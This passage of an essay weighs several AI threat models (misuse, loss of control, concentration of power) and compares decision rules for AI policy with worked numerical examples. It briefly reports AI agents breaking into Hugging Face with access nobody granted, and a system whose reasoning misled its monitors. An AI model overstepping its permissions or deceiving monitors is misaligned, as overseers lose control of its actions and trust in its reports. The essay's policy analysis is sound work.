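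This is a good argument for using one threat model per project, but a weak one for using a single model across the whole field. *Model Pluralism* (Veit 2019) describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's argument that dividing scientists among several theories can help them find the right one. The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose exactly one of two threat models is correct, and there is a 70% chance that it is the first. Ten teams working on the correct model would have a 90% chance of finding an adequate safeguard, and five teams would have an 80% chance. The overall chance of success is then 63% if all ten teams work on the likelier model, and 80% if they split evenly.

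The other argument for choosing one model is that people can recover from a wave of fraud or a bad decade for young workers, but not from extinction. So perhaps the threat model with the irreversible outcome should outweigh the rest, even if it is improbable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder view, held by some experts, that loss of control is likely enough to merit attention because it could be so severe. This view is much easier to defend than the claim that loss of control should come before everything else.

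The stronger claim doesn't settle which threat model to choose. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes is irreversible too, and a dictatorship whose army is made up of obedient AI systems might be as well. The remedies also conflict, since keeping the best AI in a few trusted hands guards against terrorists but makes it easier for those few to seize power. Somebody still has to compare the probabilities, which the argument seemed to make unnecessary. Irreversibility is a good reason not to discard a threat model just because it seems unlikely, but it doesn't justify discarding the others.

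The choice also depends partly on differences in values that better forecasts wouldn't settle. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) compares researchers who focus on the control of powerful AI with those who focus on harms such as discrimination. The first group's work mostly reflects concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the second group's gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

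Bristow and colleagues nonetheless object to treating these groups as two teams. Many people agree with parts of both positions, and both groups worry about competitive pressure and want stronger regulation. Once people sort themselves into camps, fewer of them can vouch for one side to the other. So a field that commits to one threat model may reduce trust between the groups, even if it picks the right model.

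### What biologists learned from false models

Biologists have long made the case for keeping several models. In 1966, the ecologist Richard Levins argued that a model of a population can't maximize generality, realism and precision at once. A model that included everything about the fish in a lake would need too many measurements, and nobody could solve its equations or make sense of the answers. Modellers therefore give something up. Someone who manages one fishery can give up generality, while a theorist with a few elegant equations gives up realism. Levins preferred to give up precision and predict whether a quantity would rise or fall, but not by how much.

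Threat models of AI involve similar compromises. The ransomware model by Murray and colleagues has realistic steps and precise numbers, but it covers only one kind of criminal attacking one kind of victim. The simple model of an intelligence explosion gives precise results for any rate at which ideas get harder to find, but it assumes that only research effort limits progress. Kulveit and colleagues' account of disempowerment is fairly realistic and covers economies, cultures and governments, but it predicts no dates. Giving any of these models the quality it lacks would take away some of what makes it useful.

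If every model is partly false, a modeller needs a way to tell which results to trust. Levins suggested building several models with different simplifications and looking for results they share, which he called robust. In one of his examples, quite different models all implied that species in uncertain environments evolve to cope with a broader range of conditions.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that the three qualities don't always conflict and, more seriously, that agreement between false models isn't evidence that the result they agree on is true. The models may agree because they share an assumption. Levins replied that his models had a common core, which observations could support, and differed in the simplifications around it. If a result holds under every reasonable change to the simplifications, it depends on the core. Such a result is about as trustworthy as the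 core, which researchers still have to test against observations.

People who fear criminals, people who fear misaligned AI systems and people who expect a normal technology can all support giving AI systems narrow permissions. Their reasons all rely on the idea that a system does less damage if it can reach less. That idea is mostly correct, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained access that nobody had granted them, so written permissions may not limit what a system can actually reach.

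A shared assumption can make it much more likely that several models are all wrong. If three models each have a 20% chance of being wrong about something, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. If they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and its being false would make them all wrong, that chance is at least 10%. Adding more models with the same assumption would not bring it below 10%.

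In 2002, the philosopher Sandra Mitchell gave a different reason to keep several models, using the example of how insect colonies divide their labour. One model attributes the division to genetic differences between workers, another to learning, and another to simple interactions that produce the pattern without any plan. Each model describes what a single cause would do alone. The models needn't compete, because several causes can act in the same colony. To explain a particular colony, a biologist has to work out how the causes combined.

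The two explanations of the Hugging Face break-in, faulty training and poor isolation, fit this pattern because the attack needed both. But Mitchell's approach works only for causes that can operate together.

Veit goes further than Mitchell. He distinguishes four grades of pluralism about models:

- Different phenomena need different models.
- Different aspects of one phenomenon need different models.
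- At least some single aspects need several models each.
- Almost every aspect does.

He defends the last grade. The first is hardly controversial, and it covers much of the variety in AI threat models, since a chatbot that helps a terrorist and a labour market without jobs are different phenomena. The third seems justified for questions that nobody understands well, such as how an AI system acquires its aims. The last grade looks excessive as a rule for policy. For example, a regulator who wants to know how many customers a chatbot has needs a good count, and a second model would add very little.

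Veit is more persuasive about the danger of judging all models by one standard. The economist Milton Friedman held that only a model's predictive power matters, while the philosopher Karl Popper held that only its falsifiability does. If researchers applied Friedman's standard strictly, they would have to discard every model of an AI catastrophe, because none has a record of predicting one. They would lose some bad models, but also the ones that help them decide what to investigate.

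### The workshop's case for several models

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop with 22 experts, describes the need for several risk models as a point of emerging consensus and as "a feature rather than a problem to be solved". The first of its two reasons is that different decisions need different models. A regulator deciding whether an AI system has crossed a threshold needs a model that is clear near that threshold, while a company choosing between safeguards needs one that traces the steps those safeguards would interrupt. A model built for both purposes may distort both answers.

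The second reason resembles Levins's. If models with different assumptions give similar estimates, people can be more confident in the result. If the estimates differ, comparing the models shows which assumption matters most. Suppose one model puts the yearly damage from a type of attack at $50 million and another at $500 million, and the only important difference is that the second assumes attackers will share their tools. The next step is to find out whether they do. Models that give different totals can also rank the safeguards in the same order, which may be all a company needs to know.

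Weather forecasters and epidemiologists already combine several models numerically. The comparison with AI is limited because weather forecasters find out the next day which model did best and can give it more weight, whereas people who model AI catastrophes get no such feedback.

The workshop also covered only catastrophic misuse (cyberattacks and biological, chemical and nuclear weapons) and parts of loss of control. Its reasons apply well to two models of ransomware, which share a definition of ransomware and of what would count as damage, but they don't automatically apply to *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology", which disagree about how the world works.

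### Contradictions, shared errors and convenient choices

Some threat models contradict each other. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the *AI 2027* side, rejects six theses of "AI as Normal Technology". These include the claims that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them, and that policymakers can give low priority to a category of "speculative" risks.

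Accepting several models of the kind Levins described doesn't remove these contradictions. People can use both a globe and a street map that treats the ground as flat, because the mapmaker isn't claiming that the Earth is flat. But Narayanan and Kapoor claim that control without alignment can work, and their critics claim that it will fail against a superintelligence. At most one of these claims is true of any given AI system. A safety team can keep both as hypotheses and use each to decide what to watch for, but when it decides whether to give a system more access, it has to allow for one of them being wrong.

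Rival threat models can also share an error. In the joint essay published by Asterisk, both sides agreed that before strong AGI, AI would mostly function as a tool and couldn't operate autonomously for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents spent days pursuing their own plans against Hugging Face. Both sides could reply that a few days isn't long, and that the agents achieved little of value to anyone. Still, the incident makes the agreement of two opposed camps look like weaker evidence than it did at the time, when it seemed strong.

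The problem is worse when the models come from one source. If one AI model plays several experts, as in Murray and colleagues' cyber models, their agreement is much less reassuring than agreement between separate people. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also raises a concern about circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of systems whose risks are being estimated. As these systems become more capable, their answers could become strategically biased.

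The most practical objection to keeping several models is that people can pick whichever one suits them. A company that sells a powerful AI system could cite the danger of misuse when it refuses to let journalists investigate the system, then cite the danger of concentrated power when it wants more customers and promises AI for everyone. Both threat models are reasonable, and the company would never have to say anything false. Someone who held it to a single threat model would at least notice when it switched to the other.

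That is an advantage of choosing one model, but it doesn't require everyone to choose the same one. A company could state in advance which threat models it will consult for which decisions, and publicly explain any departure. An outsider could then ask why the danger of concentrated power counted in the decision about the launch but not in the one about the journalists. Without such a rule, people who keep several models can easily use them as an excuse to do what they already wanted to do.

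### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues have made the largest attempt to put opposed views in one document. Over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of their report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Kapoor and Kasirzadeh belonged to the writing group, and Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton were among the senior advisers. Such a varied group could hardly have agreed on a single threat model, and the writers didn't try to produce one.

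On loss of control, they write that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They don't say who is right, and they also leave the question of jobs open. Some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect wages and employment to fall significantly if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks.

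Bengio and colleagues identify where experts disagree, and they say that a loss of control would need AI systems with sufficient abilities, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. An optimist and a pessimist can go through these conditions and find the one they dispute. This is more useful to a minister than a list of opinions, which would include an expert to support almost any policy. The economists' dispute is likewise partly about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear.

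The approach still has drawbacks. "Some experts" could mean five people or five hundred, and the paper gives no probabilities for loss of control. It acknowledges that policymakers must prepare for a risk whose likelihood, nature and timing are uncertain, but makes no policy recommendations. That was probably necessary to get so many governments involved.

Dividing the subject into chapters also forced the writers to choose between threat models to some extent. They put loss of control under "malfunctions", a word that suits a faulty AI system better than a society that hands over its decisions willingly. They explain in a footnote that the chapter covers only "active" loss of control. The "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily, is partly covered in a chapter on human autonomy that also deals with critical thinking and companion apps. Kulveit and colleagues' threat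 model therefore has no chapter of its own, although nobody decided that it was wrong. The writers also use "systemic" for risks that come from widespread use of AI, while the EU's AI Act uses it for risks that come from the most advanced AI.

Bengio and colleagues considered research published before December 2025 and concluded that AI systems couldn't yet operate autonomously for as long as a loss of control would require. The events of July 2026 make that conclusion look less secure, but because they separated the three conditions, it is easier to see what needs revising. The break-in showed that AI systems had become more able to work without supervision and were willing to break rules, in an environment with weak isolation. It showed much less about whether they would keep resisting people determined to regain control, and the experts who called extinction implausible can still reasonably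 say so.

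## How to decide when several models are in use

Bengio and colleagues could leave the disputes open because they made no policy recommendations. A minister who reads their report still has to decide whether to restrict AI systems, inspect the companies that build them, or do neither. If she finds several threat models plausible, she can weight them and average what they imply, choose the measure with the smallest regret in the worst case, or start with measures that rank the same under each model.

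### Three measures under three threat models

In an invented example, a government is choosing between three measures. Tight access limits would reserve the most capable AI systems for approved customers. Audits with incident reporting would send independent inspectors into AI companies and require the companies to disclose serious failures. Wide release would let anyone use the systems or download them. The table shows, on an arbitrary scale, how much harm each measure would prevent if a given threat model were right. A negative figure means the measure would add harm.

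| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight access limits | 8 | 2 | −3 |
| Audits with incident reporting | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Wide release | −5 | 0 | 6 |

Limiting access to the best AI works best against misuse because it keeps criminals from using it, but it also leaves it with a few companies and their chosen customers. Wide release has the opposite effects.

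To average, the minister gives each model a weight, with the weights adding up to 1:

average for a measure = sum, over all the models, of (weight of the model × harm prevented under that model)

Suppose she gives misuse a weight of 0.5, loss of control 0.3 and concentration of power 0.2. Access limits then score (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × −3) = 4.0. Audits score 4.3 and wide release −1.3, so she picks audits. A colleague who prefers weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 5.7 for access limits and 4.2 for audits. A much smaller disagreement would also change the answer. If the other two weights stay in a ratio of three to two, access limits overtake audits once the weight on misuse passes about 0.535, and hardly anyone could justify choosing 0.54 over 0.50.

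It is also unclear what the weights mean. They are probabilities if exactly one of the models is right, but a country could face terrorists, disobedient AI systems and a power grab in the same decade. If all three models were right and the harms simply added up, audits would prevent 13 units of harm, access limits 7 and wide release 1, so the colleague who gave misuse a weight of 0.7 because it seemed the most likely threat would have picked the wrong measure.

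### Where the weights come from

Weather forecasters can weight each model by its recent record, a method called Bayesian model averaging. *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting in Hungary* (2012) tested using between 10 and 60 days of past forecasts and settled on 28. *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013) covers both wind speed and temperature, and recommends about 35 days. With 35 days or more, the range that the averaged forecast expected to contain the actual temperature on five days out of six did so very close to that often.

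A month is enough to tell which of two weather models is better because the evidence accumulates daily. Suppose one model gives a 60% probability each day to the weather that occurs the next day, and another gives it 50%. If the days are independent, 28 days favour the better model by about 165 to 1. Three years without an AI catastrophe favour an annual risk of 1% over one of 10% by only 1.33 to 1.

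Climate models are a harder case, even though researchers have plenty of data. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) quotes the UN's climate panel, which found no universal and robust method for weighting them. Weighting is difficult because a model can match the historical record on some variables without being good at predicting the future climate, as *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022) points out. The problem is worse for AI threat models, since a good record of predicting benchmark scores and spending is weak evidence that a model is right about whether AI systems will seize power.

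In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities as a basis for AI policy. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no past cases or precise rules to calculate from, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a policy's effects are uncertain in direction as well as size. In the example, the minister might not know whether access limits score 8 against misuse or make matters worse by leaving everyone dependent on one flawed AI model.

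This is a strong objection to treating 4.3 as a measurement. But a minister who refuses to write down weights still has to choose, and her choice will favour some models over others. If she writes the weights down, her colleagues can at least see which models she is relying on and how small a change in the weights would reverse the decision.

Better weights wouldn't correct an error that all the models share. The scores in all three columns are based on the assumption that inspectors can find out what an AI system is doing. That assumption could be wrong. Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the system's own reasoning misled them. If audits worked only half as well under every model, their average score with the first set of weights would fall from 4.3 to 2.15, and access limits would score much higher. The minister couldn't have discovered this problem by comparing the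 models, because they all share the assumption.

### The smallest worst-case regret

Economists who study climate policy have an alternative that needs no weights, called minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what a measure achieves and what the best available measure would have achieved:

regret of a measure under a model = harm prevented by the best measure under that model − harm prevented by this measure

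The minister finds each measure's largest regret under any of the models, then picks the measure for which that figure is smallest.

| Measure | Regret under misuse | Regret under loss of control | Regret under concentration of power | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight access limits | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Audits with incident reporting | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Wide release | 13 | 5 | 0 | 13 |

Audits are the best overall choice whatever probabilities people assign to the three models, because they are the best measure under one model and nearly the best under the other two.

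*Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies the rule on a much larger scale. The researchers took 100 model structures from the published literature, worked out the best emissions policy for each, and then looked for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all 100. The rule favoured faster cuts. The researchers still averaged over uncertain numbers within each structure, and used the regret rule only to compare policies across structures. This approach would suit AI quite well. Analysts could average over the number of ransomware gangs, on which they have some records, and use regret to compare misuse with loss of control.

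However, the rule considers only the models on the list. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) criticizes an earlier climate study for assuming without justification that one of six prominent models was correct. It suggests that planners grade how far each model belongs among the serious possibilities, without assuming that any of them is right. This is more honest, but it doesn't account for models missing from the list. For example, the minister's table has no column for Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and grading the other three columns wouldn't show how the measures perform against it.

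A single extreme model can also decide the result. Suppose the people who fear concentrated power now claim that wide release would prevent 20 units of harm instead of 6. The worst-case regret of audits rises to 16, while that of wide release stays at 13, so the rule now picks wide release. It would do so even if the minister gave that model only a 1% chance of being right. Averaging is much less sensitive to the change, since with the first set of weights the average for wide release rises only to 1.5. Anyone who knows that a government uses minimax regret therefore has a reason to exaggerate. The government can exclude models that are too implausible, but then it has to judge how plausible each one is, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

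A stranger fault is that adding an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose an official proposes to confine the best AI to its developer and the security services, which would score 15 against misuse and −10 under each of the other models. The minister rejects this option because its worst-case regret is 16. But it has raised the best score against misuse, from which regret is measured, from 8 to 15. The worst-case regret of audits is now 11, so she chooses access limits, whose worst-case regret is 9, although she has learned nothing new about either.

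### Measures that every model supports

The remaining rule is to act on rankings that hold under every model. In the example, no two of the three measures stay in the same order under every model. Access limits beat audits only under misuse, and wide release beats the other two only under concentration of power. However, audits are better than doing nothing under every model, because their score is positive in every column.

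Narayanan and Kapoor recommend looking for policies like this, which they call "no regret" because the policies help no matter what AI turns out to be. Such policies can still involve regret in the stricter sense used by the minimax rule. If the misuse model is right, for example, audits prevent 4 units of harm, while access limits would have prevented 8. This matters only if the government can't do both, for instance because the legislature has time for only one AI bill this year. The "no regret" test also sets no minimum benefit, so a measure that scored 0.1 in every column would pass.

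People can use this approach without settling their dispute over threat models, and opposed groups already have. In a joint essay in Asterisk in November 2025, the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted developers to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reasons for believing their AI systems are safe. They also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for independent researchers, and governments with enough technical expertise to follow what companies are doing. They agreed that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and shouldn't give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is.

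The two sides support these measures for different reasons. For the *AI 2027* side, disclosure matters because a company might automate its research in secret and lose control of the result. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data, among other things, to slow such research, but they still want the public to know about safety incidents. Both sides also want safeguards that work even if nobody solves alignment, but they disagree about how long those safeguards would hold.

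In an incompletely theorised agreement, a term from law, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why, as when judges reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas proposed such agreements for AI policy, so that researchers concerned with near-term harms could work with those concerned about the long term. They also recognised that these agreements can be brittle, serve only as a stopgap, or rest on vague principles.

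People with different threat models can all support a law that requires "independent audits" and then disagree about what the auditors should look for. A person worried about misuse would have them check whether the AI system refuses to help with weapons. Someone worried about loss of control would want them to look for signs of deception during training, and someone worried about concentrated power would want them to check whether the system has secret loyalties to the company's owners. If there is money for only one of these inspections, the three will disagree again about which one to choose.

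Bristow and colleagues suggest reducing the problem by giving different departments responsibility for different concerns. Each could then run its own inspection. The finance ministry would still have to divide the budget, but it could give each department a share, which is easier than choosing one concern over the others. Bristow and colleagues also cite open letters as examples of what a broad coalition can ask for. These letters called for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI and for legal protection of independent evaluators.

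### The Singapore Consensus

The largest recent agreement of this kind came out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed as individuals, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, Huawei, the EU's AI Office and the campaign group ControlAI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the result under four headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling AI systems once they are in use, and societal resilience. Resilience became a separate heading that year because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

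This agenda covers each of the main threat models. For misuse, it includes uplift studies and the screening of DNA orders. For loss of control, it includes tests that still work when an AI system knows it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor's favoured strategy is resilience. A companion report adds ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

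This agreement is impressive, but it is about research. Casper and Mindermann write that the consensus is "not a policy document", and that sharing safety research often does little harm to the competitive position of companies or countries. On open-weight systems, for instance, contributors want developers to test what people could do with a system after deliberately retraining it for harm, and they want better ways to remove dangerous knowledge permanently. People who would ban open-weight releases and people who would encourage them can endorse both proposals.

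Agreement also doesn't put a measure into practice, and a measure that everyone supports may still not be a priority for any of them. Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan complain in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on audits and transparency, which both sides want. California had by then made incident reporting compulsory, so states can move faster.

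### Buying time to learn

If the minister could find out which model was right before she acted, she could choose the best measure for it. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that would prevent an average of (0.5 × 8) + (0.3 × 5) + (0.2 × 6) = 6.7 units of harm, compared with 4.3 for audits. Perfect information would therefore be worth 2.4 units, more than half of what audits achieve. Real evidence is never perfect and would be worth less, but the possible gain is a good argument for funding it. The joint essay says its authors are working on ways to tell early which of their two futures is coming.

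Winter and Bullock (2026) base their strategy in *Radical Optionality* on this idea. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now, but to hire experts, secure access to information and create flexible legal powers so that they can act competently if a serious danger becomes clear. They stress that this preparation takes years, so a government that waits for proof before starting will be too late. They would spend almost any amount of money on it, because they think even a 5% chance of improving the outcome of a change as large as the Industrial Revolution would justify the cost.

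Some people would instead respond to such high stakes by banning dangerous AI development immediately. Winter and Bullock reply that authoritarian states would carry on, and that powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. The first reply is much weaker if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Winter and Bullock's strategy also relies on warning signs appearing in time. It suits someone who expects trouble to grow gradually, but someone who expects a sudden jump in abilities will think the government may lose its chance to act while it is still preparing.

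### Open release and central control

Even after a government audits an AI system thoroughly, it must still choose between limiting access to the system and allowing its wide release. Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise is unlikely to work here, because the same measure reduces one danger and increases another.

Given the figures in the table, access limits are the better choice under both numerical rules. They have the higher average with either set of weights, and their worst-case regret is 9, compared with 13 for wide release. If the weight on loss of control stays at 0.3, wide release has the higher average only when the weight on concentrated power rises from 0.2 to more than 0.44.

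Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, would dispute the figures before the weights. AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons need, and they estimate that the best AI systems are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. If so, access limits only delay attackers. Suppose the limits prevent 1 unit of misuse instead of 8, and wide release adds 1 unit instead of 5. With the original weights, wide release then scores higher, 0.7 to 0.5.

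So the decision depends partly on the length of the delay, which people can measure. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight systems are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. What defenders do with the time also matters. Twelve months might be enough for hospitals to repair the flaws a new AI system can find, whereas three might achieve very little. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions could help briefly in this way, but they think the urgent task is to strengthen defences.

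Officials often choose between threat models without noticing. FAS and FLI's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) observes that policymakers' broader views of AI, which are often implicit, shape how they respond to cyber risks. Someone who sees AI as hype will think people overrate these risks, while someone who sees it as a normal technology may expect defensive systems to spread and make the risks manageable.

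People disagree even more sharply about central control. Winter and Bullock describe a proposal by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner that the US government stop private companies from working on transformative AI and run a single national project instead. This would end the race between American companies and might make it harder for spies to steal an AI model. It would also give one government sole control of the technology, which people who fear concentrated power want to prevent, and research on audits would not resolve that disagreement.

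Part of the disagreement is about values. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a family that might die in an engineered epidemic could also reasonably reject the belief that open release is safe enough. The principle supports demanding good evidence for a restriction more convincingly than it supports preferring release whenever the evidence is unclear.

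When the evidence is this poor, it makes sense to give extra weight to whether a government could undo its choice. A company that withholds a system today can still release it next year, but nobody can recall an open-weight system once people have downloaded it. That favours waiting, at least for systems with dangerous abilities. Central control is reversible in principle, but the people who would have to give it up gain power from it, and Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory regimes are harder to change than one might expect. A legislature could reduce that danger by setting an expiry date for any limit on access. Officials who wanted to extend the limit would then have to show how much time it had given defenders and how defenders had used that time.
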